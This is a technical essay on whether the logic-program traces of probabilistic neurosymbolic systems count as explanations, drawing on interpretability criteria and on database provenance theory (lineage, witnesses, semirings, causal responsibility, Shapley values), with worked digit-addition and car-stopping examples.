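# Do probabilistic neurosymbolic systems explain themselves? What lineage through a logic program shows

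## The claim, the systems it describes and the tests for a trace

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules. In a probabilistic neurosymbolic system, a neural network takes a raw input such as an image and outputs probabilities for a few named properties, called concepts, such as "this image shows a 3" or "there is a red light ahead". A logic program, usually written by hand, then computes the answer from these concepts. The common alternative is an end-to-end model, a single network that maps the input to the answer with no prescribed symbolic step.

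Researchers who build such systems often say that the detour through logic makes the answers explainable. Valentin, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference*, put it in one sentence: unlike a purely neural black box, the logic program provides "a clear lineage of how a result is derived". "Lineage" is a database term, and in its strict sense it means the set of all input facts that contributed to a result. Here it stands loosely for the whole derivation. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Programming in Scallop*, a tutorial on a language for writing these systems, start from the same contrast, calling the logic program interpretable and the deep network not. The boldest version is in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026), which describes the representations in a symbolic system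 as "human-understandable by construction". (The same paper concedes that in its main example, a prover called NLProlog, the text-similarity scoring inside each proof step stays opaque.)

An example in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) shows why the claim is appealing. It comes from CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with questions about the objects in them. The system wrongly answers "rubber". Its developers can inspect the intermediate symbols and find that the network mistook a green cylinder for rubber when its material was hard to make out. If a model had produced the same answer directly, they would have had no intermediate symbols to inspect.

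By October 2026 the wording had changed. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write in *DPNL*, a paper on a newer version of the same inference algorithm, that the symbolic component makes explicit how the intermediate predictions combine into the output, "providing a structured and inspectable reasoning process". This claim is smaller because it covers how the predictions are combined but not where they came from, and because a process can be inspectable without anyone understanding it.

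A month later, *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) put conditions on the claim. The paper reports the discussions of a working group at a workshop of the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Genevès is an author of all three papers, so the qualification comes from within the field. According to the paper, neurosymbolic models can typically count as interpretable by design when the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols have the same meaning in the neural and symbolic components. It adds that such an explanation reports the symbolic computation faithfully but does not explain how the network produced its symbols.

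Either condition can fail, depending on how a system works. The rest of this section covers how these systems work, then returns to what "interpretable" should mean.

The claim applies only to neurosymbolic systems that derive every answer through the logic program. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) offers a much more general definition, in which a model consists of a logic and a neural "belief" over the possible states of affairs. Many designs fit that definition but leave no derivation. The semantic loss, for example, uses the rules during training to penalise inconsistent outputs, and afterwards the network produces answers without them. Another family of designs extracts rules from a trained network. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), such rules often explain an approximation of the network's decision boundary, and the network's internal computation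 may be quite different.

### Facts, rules and derivations

A logic program consists of facts and rules. A fact is a statement assumed to be true, such as `red_light(img)`, "there is a red light in the image img". A rule has the form `h :- b1, b2`, which reads "h holds whenever b1 and b2 both hold". Names that begin with a capital letter are variables, and a rule applies to anything that can replace them. A query is a statement for the program to prove. The program works backwards from the query, finding a rule whose left side matches it, then trying to prove each item on the right side, until only facts remain. The resulting tree of rule applications is a derivation, or proof. If no derivation exists, the statement counts as false.

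Classical logic programs cannot represent a fact that is only probably true. ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language, attaches a probability to each fact. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extended ProbLog so that a neural network can supply the probability. A fact whose probability comes from a network is called a neural fact. DeepProbLog has become the standard reference point for this family of systems, and most of the later systems discussed here keep its basic layout, in which a network turns the input into probabilities of concepts and a logic program uses them to compute the answer.

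Its standard example is the addition of two handwritten digits, with images from MNIST, a much-used collection of such digits. The whole program takes two lines:

```
nn(m_digit, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image, D).
addition(First, Second, Sum) :- digit(First, D1), digit(Second, D2), Sum is D1 + D2.
```

The first line passes an image to the network `m_digit`, which returns ten probabilities, one for each digit D the image might show. The second line defines the task. Two images add up to Sum if the first shows D1, the second shows D2, and Sum is D1 plus D2.

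Now take an image `a` of a 0 and an image `b` of a 1, and ask whether they add up to 1. In the worked example that Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, give for this query, the network puts 0.8 on `a` being a 0 and 0.1 on its being a 1. For `b` it gives 0.2 to the digit 0 and 0.6 to the digit 1. The larger digits drop out, because no pair that contains one of them can sum to 1. One derivation looks like this:

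```
addition(a, b, 1)
  digit(a, 0)     0.8   (network)
  digit(b, 1)     0.6   (network)
  1 is 0 + 1            (arithmetic)
```

The derivation in which `a` is 0 and `b` is 1 has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The only other derivation, in which `a` is 1 and `b` is 0, has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Each image shows only one digit, so the two derivations cannot both hold, and the probability that the sum is 1 is 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50.

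The second example is a car that must stop if its camera image shows a red light or a pedestrian. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use it throughout their introduction to the subject, as a simplified version of a task with real dashcam images. They state the rule as a logical formula. Written as a program it becomes:

```
nn(m_red, [X]) :: red_light(X).
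nn(m_ped, [X]) :: pedestrian(X).
stop(X) :- red_light(X).
stop(X) :- pedestrian(X).
```

Suppose, with Marconato and colleagues, that for some image the network gives 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. A derivation of the decision to stop is then very short:

```
stop(img)
  red_light(img)     0.9   (network)
```

There is again a second derivation, through `pedestrian(img)`. Both derivations can hold at once, unlike the two readings of the digits, because a street can have both a red light and a pedestrian.

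Both examples are instances of one formula. Write *i* for the input, *x* for a complete assignment of values to the *m* concepts, *S* for the function that the logic program computes, and π for the network's probabilities. The probability of an answer *o* is

$$p(o \mid i) = \sum_{x \,:\, S(x) = o} \; \prod_{k=1}^{m} \pi_k(x_k \mid i)$$

The system computes an answer's probability by taking every assignment of the concepts that leads to that answer, multiplying the network's probabilities within each assignment, and adding up the products. The multiplication assumes that the concepts are independent given the input. There can be a very large number of assignments to sum over, which is the main practical obstacle for these systems.

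### How training on answers reaches the network

How the network learns matters a great deal for the lineage claim, because it is usually trained without labels for the concepts. Manhaeve and colleagues trained their digit network on pairs of images labeled only with the sum of their digits. The training data included the fact that two images add up to 8, but never that the first was a 3. Li and colleagues call this algorithmic supervision.

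It works because the formula above is a sum of products, and one can differentiate a sum of products. Let *P* be the probability that the system assigns to the correct answer, *L* the loss (typically −log *P*, which shrinks as *P* approaches 1), p̂ⱼ the network's outputs and θ one of its internal parameters. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial P} \sum_j \frac{\partial P}{\partial \hat{p}_j} \, \frac{\partial \hat{p}_j}{\partial \theta}$$

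The logic program supplies the middle factor, which measures how much the probability of the answer would rise if the network assigned a slightly higher probability to a given concept. Ordinary backpropagation inside the network supplies the last factor.

In the addition example, suppose the training label for `a` and `b` is a sum of 1. Raising the probability that `a` is a 0 raises *P* at a rate of 0.6, because the network currently gives `b` a 0.6 probability of being a 1. Raising the probability that `a` is a 1 raises *P* at a rate of only 0.2. So the update pushes three times as hard towards reading `a` as a 0 as towards reading it as a 1, purely because of how the network already reads `b`. Over many thousands of pairs, these updates usually produce a working digit classifier. In the 2018 experiments, the system reached a higher score on sums than an end-to-end network that sorted each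 pair of images directly into one of the 19 possible sums, and it did so faster. With a small change to the program, a model trained on one-digit numbers could also add three-digit numbers, which the end-to-end network could not do.

Manhaeve and colleagues describe the boundary between the logic program and the network as an interface, "with both sides treating the other as a black box". The logic program receives probabilities and has no access to the parameters behind them. The network receives a gradient, which does not contain names such as `digit` and `red_light`. A programmer typed those names, and they help people read the program but have no effect on the arithmetic of training.

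### Four tests for a trace

A trace is the part of a derivation that a person sees, in whatever form. Whether it explains anything depends on what one asks of an explanation, and the literature is less settled on this than the confident use of "interpretable" suggests. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used the word for several different ideas, mostly without defining it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and uses Lipton's categories.

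Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should design interpretable models from the start, because explaining a black box afterwards can perpetuate bad practice and do serious harm. Neurosymbolic systems only partly fit this argument, the best known in the literature, because a logic program looks like the kind of model Rudin wanted but the network that feeds it does not. Lipton, however, denied that rule-based systems are intrinsically interpretable, because an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, went further: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." Their example was attention, the weights by which a language model draws on different parts of its input. Researchers had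 treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning.

The lineage claim combines four claims, each of which would need its own test: that the trace is faithful to the computation, that its symbols mean what their names suggest, that its readers can understand it, and that it answers the question they asked. A trace can pass any one of these tests and fail the next, and each test concerns a different step between the image and the person.

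**Faithfulness** concerns the symbolic step, from the probabilities of the concepts to the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind a prediction, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

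On this test the logic program has an advantage. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a neural model will be strictly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness. A derivation need not approximate anything, because the answer follows from the listed facts and rules, and anyone can rerun them. Some information is still lost when a system displays only one of several derivations. In the addition example the more likely derivation accounts for 0.48 of the 0.50, so little is missing, but other cases may divide more evenly.

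The advantage also does not extend to the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that an independent check could refute any explanation, and cites a criterion from 2018: a method whose output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights explains nothing about that model. If we randomise the weights of the digit network, `addition(a, b, 1)` still has the same two derivations. Only the probabilities change, and perhaps the choice of which derivation to display. The derivations, which are the part of the trace that looks like reasoning, therefore carry no information about the network, and anything the trace reveals about it is in the ten numbers the network outputs for each image.

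**Meaning** concerns the step before that, from the image to the concept. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive explanation, which requires interpretable inputs. For the logic program, those inputs are the concepts. Marconato and colleagues count interpretability among the benefits of neurosymbolic systems, but note that it depends on the network having connected each concept to the right thing in the world.

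The car example shows why we cannot assume this. Swapping the words `red_light` and `pedestrian` everywhere in the program does not change the decision for any image. Training a network only on "stop" and "go" labels therefore does not force it to distinguish the two concepts, and it may report a red light whenever a person steps into the road. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, where the system reaches correct answers, consistent with the rules, from wrongly grounded concepts. The trace would then show `stop` following from `red_light`. It would be faithful to how the program computed the decision, but an investigator who believed it would look for a traffic light that wasn't there.

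**Comprehension** concerns the person who reads the trace. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present in understandable terms to a human, so it depends on the reader as well as the system. The paper criticizes much of the field for relying on "you'll know it when you see it" and proposes experiments instead. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and have to say what would need to change to get a different one. Researchers can use a stand-in such as the length of the explanation, but only after experiments with people have validated it.

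The trace of even a tiny program can mislead its readers. Suppose an image contains a red light and a pedestrian, the network is sure of both, and the trace shows only the derivation through the red light. A reader would naturally conclude that the car could drive on if the light turned green, but it would still have to stop for the pedestrian. Larger programs are also harder to simulate in Lipton's sense, which requires that a person be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton distinguishes the size of the whole model from the amount of computation behind a single prediction. This distinction is useful for logic programs because two lines of code can have a huge number of derivations.

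A trace can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical text classifier whose "explanation" highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether. A faithful trace can also be useless, since a flawless record of a million rule applications would be no help to a reader. Faithfulness therefore has to be checked against the computation, and usefulness has to be tested in an experiment with readers.

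**Relevance**, the last test, concerns what to show to whom. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. People rarely want the complete cause of an event; they select one or two causes. They also ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the other thing unsaid. As *Explainable AI* (2017) points out, such questions can be easier to answer, because one need only find the difference between the two cases.

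A trace answers some contrastive questions well. If a passenger asks why the car stopped rather than driving on, the relevant fact is the red light, which appears in the derivation. But suppose someone asks why the system in the addition example took the sum to be 1 rather than 7, when the second image could pass for a 7. The derivation of 1 does not include 7. The person can run a second query, `addition(a, b, 7)`, and compare its eight derivations with the original two. The comparison will lead back to the network giving more probability to `digit(b, 1)` than to `digit(b, 7)`. The program cannot explain why the network did so, which is probably what the person wanted to know.

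Miller also found that citing probabilities explains less to people than citing causes. In a neurosymbolic trace, people recognise the rule "stop if there is a red light" as a reason, but the 0.9 beside it is a statistic with no account of what in the image produced it.

Whether a trace is enough of an explanation depends largely, then, on who wants it and why. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up by Jacovi and Goldberg, lists several uses for explanations, among them learning to make better decisions, checking that the explainer understands correctly, and assigning blame to a component. An engineer who wants to know whether to repair the rules or retrain the network may get all she needs from the trace. If the fault is in the network, she will then need another tool to find out why it detected a red light.

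## What lineage through a logic program records and leaves out

Database researchers have long studied which stored data a query result depends on. Database queries and logic programs both derive new facts from given ones by fixed rules, so their definitions apply to neurosymbolic systems almost unchanged, as do the theorems about what each kind of record omits.

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, survey these records with the help of a small travel portal. Three of them form a series from least to most detailed: lineage, why-provenance and how-provenance. In the notation of logic programs, the portal's database looks like this:

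```
t1: agency(baytours, san_francisco, "415-1200").
t2: agency(harborcruz, santa_cruz, "831-3000").
t3: tour(baytours, san_francisco, cable_car, 50).
t4: tour(baytours, santa_cruz, bus, 100).
t5: tour(baytours, santa_cruz, boat, 250).
t6: tour(baytours, monterey, boat, 400).
t7: tour(harborcruz, monterey, boat, 200).
t8: tour(harborcruz, carmel, train, 90).
```

### Three records of one answer

A customer wants the names and phone numbers of all agencies that run boat tours. The query is a single rule:

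```
boat_agency(Name, Phone) :- agency(Name, City, Phone), tour(Name, Dest, boat, Price).
```

One answer is BayTours, 415-1200. Its lineage, in the strict sense, is {t1, t5, t6}, which are the agency's entry and its two boat tours. Cui and colleagues formally define lineage as the largest set of facts that yields the answer and in which every fact contributes to it.

That set is correct, but it omits how the facts depend on each other. If BayTours cancelled its Monterey trip (t6), it would stay in the results because of t5. A reader who took {t1, t5, t6} for a list of requirements would expect BayTours to disappear.

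Why-provenance, which Buneman, Khanna and Tan introduced in 2001, records the alternatives separately as witnesses, sets of facts that are each sufficient for the answer. The whole database is one such set, and the number of sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of facts, so why-provenance keeps only those that form the leaves of some derivation. For BayTours these are {t1, t5} and {t1, t6}. Cheney and colleagues prove that every sufficient set contains one of the sets kept.

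How-provenance adds the way in which a derivation uses its facts. Suppose the portal lists, for each city, the phone numbers of agencies that offer tours there, and assumes that every agency offers tours in its home city:

```
serves(Name, City) :- agency(Name, City, Phone).
serves(Name, City) :- tour(Name, City, Type, Price).
listing(City, Phone) :- agency(Name, Base, Phone), serves(Name, City).
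```

BayTours appears under San Francisco both because it has its office there (t1) and because it runs a cable car tour there (t3). The phone number comes from t1 in both cases. The why-provenance consists of the sets {t1} and {t1, t3}, which don't show that one derivation uses t1 twice. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen proposed writing the provenance as a polynomial instead, which here is t1·(t1 + t3). The + joins alternatives, and the · joins facts that a derivation uses together. The polynomial expands to t1² + t1·t3, with one term for each derivation. Dropping the exponents and coefficients gives back the why-provenance, but you can't recover the polynomial from it.

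Even the polynomial lists only the leaves of each proof and omits the rules and the intermediate facts. If two different rules derive the same result from the same fact r, the polynomial is 2r, which doesn't show which rules were used. The "clear lineage" that Valentin and colleagues promised for neurosymbolic programs would require the full derivation tree, which none of these three records contains.

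### One polynomial, several questions

People can compute the polynomial once and then use it to answer different questions, because + and · can stand for any pair of operations that obey a few laws of ordinary arithmetic. Both must be associative, + must also be commutative, and · must distribute over +. There must be a 0, which changes nothing when added and makes any product that includes it 0, and a 1, which changes nothing when multiplied. A set of values with two such operations is a semiring, and it need not have subtraction or division. Provenance also requires · to be commutative.

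Take the entry that lists BayTours under Santa Cruz, where it runs a bus tour and a boat tour. Its polynomial is t1·(t4 + t5). The survey also has a version of the portal in which each fact has a confidence, with 0.7 for t1, 0.6 for t4 and 0.5 for t5. Putting different values and operations into the same polynomial gives:

| Question | + means | · means | Value of each fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
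| Does the entry hold? | or | and | true | true |
| How many derivations does it have? | addition | multiplication | 1 | 2 |
| What is the cheapest tour behind it? | minimum | addition | price, or 0 for the agency | $100 |
| How good is its best proof? | maximum | multiplication | confidence | 0.42 |

Green and colleagues proved that this substitution gives the right result for every commutative semiring, as *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) explains. The table omits the probability that the entry holds because the two derivations overlap, and combining them requires more than choosing + and · on plain numbers.

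In a neurosymbolic program, neural facts replace the database rows. If a0 stands for "image `a` shows a 0", b1 for "image `b` shows a 1", and so on, then the statement that the two images add up to 1 has the polynomial a0·b1 + a1·b0. Reading + as "or" and · as "and" gives the provenance formula, a Boolean formula that is true exactly when the result holds. Reading + as maximum and · as multiplication gives 0.48, the probability of the best derivation in the earlier example. For the car, the polynomial of `stop` is red + ped.

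In the travel portal, a row is either in the database or not, and an answer that does not follow from the rows has no provenance. A digit network instead gives some probability to all ten digits for every image, so each of the 19 possible sums has derivations whatever the images show. The sum 9 has ten witnesses, from {a0, b9} to {a9, b0}, which together contain all twenty neural facts. Its strict lineage therefore lists every digit the network could have output for either image, and the list is the same for every pair of images. Strict lineage is useless on its own in this setting, and the witnesses are more useful only with the network's probabilities attached.

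### Facts that prove themselves

So far we have assumed that an answer has finitely many derivations. With recursion, where a rule refers to its own result, it can have infinitely many. This matters in practice because programs that search for a route or follow a chain of relations need recursion. Researchers usually study the problem in Datalog, a logic programming language for databases.

Datalog researchers call a derivation a proof tree and the set of given facts at its leaves the tree's support. The why-provenance of a result is the collection of the supports of all its proof trees.

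In a recursive version of the travel portal, a customer can get from one city to another by a single tour or by a chain of tours:

```
trip(C1, C2) :- agency(N, C1, P), tour(N, C2, T, Price).
trip(C1, C2) :- trip(C1, C3), trip(C3, C2).
```

The BayTours cable car starts and ends in San Francisco, so t1 and t3 prove `trip(san_francisco, san_francisco)`. By the second rule, two such trips in a row also prove it, and so do three or four. If u stands for the provenance of this trip, then u = t1·t3 + u², and solving for u gives an infinite sum:

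$$u = t_1t_3 + t_1^2t_3^2 + 2\,t_1^3t_3^3 + 5\,t_1^4t_3^4 + \cdots$$

There are infinitely many proof trees here but only one witness, {t1, t3}. The circular proofs don't change the why-provenance because they repeat the same two facts.

Why-provenance can also include facts that are irrelevant to the result. Calautti, Livshits and colleagues (2023), in *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, use a program in which a node is accessible if it is a starting point or if two accessible nodes, which may be the same node, together unlock it. In their database, *a* is a starting point, *a* with itself unlocks *b*, *c* and *d*, and *b* with *c* unlocks *a*. Node *d* is accessible because *a* is a starting point and *a* with itself unlocks *d*, and these two facts form one witness. But a proof tree may also derive *a* from *b* and *c*, after deriving those from *a*. The support of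 that tree is all five facts in the database, so the why-provenance of *d* has a second witness that includes the facts about *b* and *c*, though neither node helps to derive *d*.

The infinite sums matter more for some questions than for others. In ordinary counting they have no value unless infinity is added to the numbers, and Bourgaux and colleagues doubt that an infinite count would be informative. Finding the lowest cost avoids the problem, because repeating a cycle never lowers the total. Ramusat, Maniu and Senellart (2021), in *A Practical Dynamic Programming Approach to Datalog Provenance Computation*, used this property to adapt Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to Datalog. In their example, a route from Paris to London has two proofs, with costs 1 and 3, and the algorithm returns 1. They built it into Soufflé, an existing Datalog system, and found that it added fairly moderate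 overhead to plain evaluation in many cases of interest. The same property holds for the most probable proof, because multiplying by another probability never raises a product. A neurosymbolic system can therefore display its most probable derivation even when there are infinitely many.

Finding all the witnesses requires ruling out unnatural trees. One can forbid trees in which a fact appears below itself, or keep only the shallowest trees, as Soufflé does when it stores derivations. Calautti, Livshits and colleagues show that both options still allow some unnatural proofs. Suppose *a* and *b* are starting points, each can unlock *c* on its own, and *c* unlocks *d* in a step that uses *c* twice. A tree for *d* may prove *c* from *a* the first time and from *b* the second. No fact in this tree appears below itself, and no shallower tree proves *d*, yet the tree gives two different reasons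 for *c*.

Their solution is the unambiguous proof tree, in which every occurrence of a fact must have the same derivation beneath it. In the example this leaves two witnesses, one that starts from *a* and one that starts from *b*, as most people would expect. The condition also excludes proofs that use a fact to derive itself. If a fact appeared below itself, the two subtrees would have to be identical, but a finite tree cannot contain a copy of itself as a smaller part. No answers are lost, because any fact that has a proof tree also has an unambiguous one.

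### Too many witnesses

Finding witnesses can take much more work than finding the answer. *Provenance Models* (Glavic, 2024), a set of course slides, starts with the most general method, which treats the program as a black box and runs it on every subset of the facts. With *n* facts, this takes 2ⁿ runs, or about a million for the twenty neural facts in the addition example.

Methods that look inside the program do better, but recursion limits them too. Calautti, Livshits and colleagues asked how hard it is to decide whether a given set of facts belongs to the why-provenance, for a fixed program and a growing database. For programs without recursion, the problem is easy enough for an ordinary first-order query to settle. With recursion it is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in all cases. It remains NP-complete if each rule may use only one derived fact, and also if only unambiguous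 proof trees count. Computing the program's answers, by contrast, takes polynomial time.

The problem is hard because a proof must use every fact in the set. It is easy to check that the facts are sufficient by running the program on them, but checking that a single proof uses them all can require searching a huge number of proof trees.

In practice, a SAT solver, a program that finds solutions to Boolean formulas, can often do this search. Calautti and colleagues encode the unambiguous proofs of a result in a formula, run the solver to find a solution, and read off a witness. They then add a condition that rules out this witness and repeat until no solutions remain. The user gets the witnesses one at a time and can stop at any point. They report encouraging results on queries and databases from the Datalog literature.

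A person reading the lineage may have to stop before the end. Suppose a program adds two four-digit numbers, with a separate image for each digit, and returns 9,999. The result has 10,000 witnesses, one for each possible first number from 0 to 9,999, and each witness contains eight neural facts.

In *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026) question the value of giving people many explanations that may differ only slightly. They propose showing a small selection whose members differ as much as possible. The user chooses a number *k*, and the system looks for the *k* witnesses with the largest sum of pairwise distances, where the distance between two witnesses is the number of facts that are in exactly one of them.

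This problem is NP-hard even for a fixed program with only one rule. The three researchers translated it into integer linear programming, a standard form for optimisation problems with whole-number variables, and used an existing solver. Exact solutions were practical only up to *k* = 3. They also developed an approximate method that guarantees at least half of the greatest possible diversity. It usually ran in well under a second, even for larger *k*, and its selections were usually close to the best possible.

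A reader of a neurosymbolic trace would also need the selection to take probability into account. The distance only counts facts, so a very diverse selection could consist entirely of readings to which the network assigned almost no probability. In the one-digit addition example, any two witnesses for the same sum share no facts, so every selection of three is equally diverse. It would probably be more helpful to choose a diverse selection from only the witnesses that carry most of the probability.

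### Equivalent programs with different provenance

A trace also depends on how the programmer happened to write the rules. Cheney and colleagues show this with two tiny programs:

```
Q:   copy(A, B) :- pair(A, B).
Q':  copy(A, B) :- pair(A, B), pair(A, C).
```

Q copies every `pair` fact. Q' copies a fact only if there is a fact `pair(A, C)` with the same first value. The copied fact always meets this condition itself, so both programs give the same answers on every database. If the database contains t = `pair(1, 2)` and t′ = `pair(1, 3)`, the answer (1, 2) has the provenance t under Q, but the polynomial t² + t·t′ and a second witness, {t, t′}, under Q'. The strict lineage also changes from {t} to {t, t′}.

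The same thing can happen in the car example. A cautious programmer might add a third rule, `stop(X) :- red_light(X), pedestrian(X)`. The rule is redundant, so no decision or probability would change. But the why-provenance would gain the witness {red, ped}, and a system that displayed it would give the impression that the car had stopped because of the red light and the pedestrian together. Two teams could take the same network, write equivalent rules and show their users different explanations of identical behaviour. Each explanation would be faithful to its own program. An engine that rewrites rules to make them run faster could cause the same discrepancy without anybody noticing.

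Minimal witnesses solve this problem. A witness is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Whether a set of facts is sufficient depends only on the program's answers, so equivalent programs have the same minimal witnesses. If a set is sufficient, some proof uses only facts from that set, and if the set is minimal, that proof must use all of them. The why-provenance therefore contains every minimal witness, and deleting the sets that contain a smaller one leaves only the minimal witnesses. In the example above, this leaves {t} for both Q and Q'.

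Checking a minimal witness is also cheap, even with recursion. Run the program on the set, then run it again with each fact removed in turn. The set is a minimal witness if the result appears in the first run and in none of the others. (This assumes that extra facts can never cancel a result, which is true of programs without negation.)

But keeping only minimal witnesses can discard a valid reason. San Francisco had the witnesses {t1} and {t1, t3}, and only {t1} is minimal. A customer who asks why BayTours appears under San Francisco would learn that the agency has its office there, but not about the cable car tour. The minimal witnesses are also not enough to reconstruct the full why-provenance.

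### What the answer needed

A witness is a set of facts sufficient to derive an answer, but people who ask for an explanation often want to know which facts were necessary. In an example from Glavic's slides, a table lists a student called Peter three times, once for each of his majors, and a query for the names of all students returns Peter. Each of the three rows is a minimal witness, but deleting any one of them doesn't change the result.

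A fact whose removal makes the result disappear is a counterfactual cause, and in this sense Peter's name has no cause. The car has the same problem when it sees both a red light and a pedestrian, because either would have been enough to make it stop. Halpern and Pearl's theory of causality handles such cases by allowing for hypothetical changes. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, adapted it to databases. A fact *t* is an actual cause if there is a set Γ of other facts, its contingency, such that the result survives the removal of Γ but not the further removal of *t*. The responsibility of *t* is

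$$\rho_t = \frac{1}{1 + \min_\Gamma |\Gamma|}$$

where the minimum is over all contingencies of *t*. A fact that the result cannot do without has responsibility 1. The red light has responsibility 1/2, since the pedestrian must be gone before the light makes a difference, and each of Peter's rows has 1/3.

Meliou and colleagues illustrate this with a query for the genres of all films directed by someone called Burton. The user has Tim Burton in mind and is surprised to find Music and Musical among the results. The lineage of these two genres contains 137 facts. For Musical, four facts rank highest by responsibility, at 1/3 each. One is the film *Sweeney Todd*, Tim Burton's only musical. The other three are the directors David, Humphrey and Tim Burton, which shows the user that her query was ambiguous. Individual musicals by Humphrey Burton rank lower, at 1/5. The lineage also contains these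 facts, but she would have had to go through it one fact at a time to find them.

Before computing causes, the user has to decide which facts may count as causes and which are background. In a neurosymbolic system, the obvious choice is to treat the neural facts as possible causes and any facts the programmer entered by hand as background.

Finding the causes is easy, at least for conjunctive queries, which are single rules without recursion. Once the background facts are fixed, the causes are exactly the facts that appear in some minimal witness, and an ordinary database query can retrieve them. Computing their responsibility is harder. If no relation appears twice in the rule, the problem is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-hard, depending on how the conditions share variables. It is solvable in polynomial time for a chain such as `r(X,Y), s(Y,Z)`, where it reduces to finding a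 minimum cut in a flow network, but NP-hard for a triangle such as `r(X,Y), s(Y,Z), t(Z,X)`.

One can also ask for the smallest set of facts whose removal would have prevented the result. This set must include at least one fact from every minimal witness, so for the car it contains both the light and the pedestrian. Buneman, Khanna and Tan proved that finding it is NP-hard in general for queries that combine joins with projection or union, roughly those in which several conditions must hold together and more than one combination of facts can produce the result.

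### How much each fact mattered

Responsibility depends only on the smallest contingency, so it is a coarse measure. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) uses a measure from game theory instead. If the facts are added to an empty database one by one in random order, the result appears at some point, and the fact that completed it gets the credit. A fact's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For a yes-or-no result that does not follow from background facts alone, the values add up to 1.

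One of their examples, originally from Salimi and colleagues, is a graph with three routes between two points, with one, two and three edges. The table compares the Shapley values with responsibility and with the causal effect, which is Salimi and colleagues' own measure. The causal effect of a fact is how much its presence raises the chance of the result when a coin flip decides whether to keep or drop each of the other facts.

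| Edge belongs to | Responsibility | Shapley value | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-edge route | 1/3 | 35/60 ≈ 0.58 | 21/32 ≈ 0.66 |
| two-edge route | 1/3 | 8/60 ≈ 0.13 | 7/32 ≈ 0.22 |
| three-edge route | 1/3 | 3/60 = 0.05 | 3/32 ≈ 0.09 |

Responsibility gives every edge the same score, because blocking the two other routes always takes the removal of just one edge from each. The Shapley value and the causal effect rank the edges in the same order but give them different scores. Livshits and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet justified preferring one measure of contribution over another, but they favour the Shapley value because it is the only measure that satisfies certain natural axioms and because many other fields use it.

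The exact Shapley value can be hard to compute. For conjunctive queries without repeated relations, it takes polynomial time if the query is hierarchical, meaning that for any two variables that the answer does not return, either the conditions containing one include all those containing the other, or no condition contains both. For all other queries in this class, the problem is as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula, which experts consider harder than NP-complete problems. The smallest hard case has three conditions, `r(X), s(X,Y), t(Y)`. In probabilistic databases, the exact probability of a result is hard to compute for the same queries. Random sampling efficiently gives good approximations of the Shapley value.

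More recent work proposes measures that take less computation. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes scoring a fact by adding up a weight for every minimal witness that contains it, with the weight depending on the witness's size. With a weight of 1 divided by the size, the edges in the graph would score 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Because the score uses only minimal witnesses, rewriting the program into an equivalent one does not change it. Computing the score is efficient whenever counting the minimal witnesses of each size is efficient. There is no single correct choice of weights. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025) explains that one extreme always favours facts in the smallest witnesses, while the other favours facts that occur in the most witnesses.

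None of these numbers depends on the probabilities the network assigned. In the addition example, all four neural facts behind the sum 1 have a Shapley value of 1/4, although one derivation has probability 0.48 and the other 0.02. The definition of Livshits and colleagues also covers queries that return a number, so it can be used to divide the probability of the result among the facts instead of its truth value. The two facts in the likely derivation then get 0.24 each and the two in the unlikely one get 0.01 each, which adds up to 0.50, the probability of the result.

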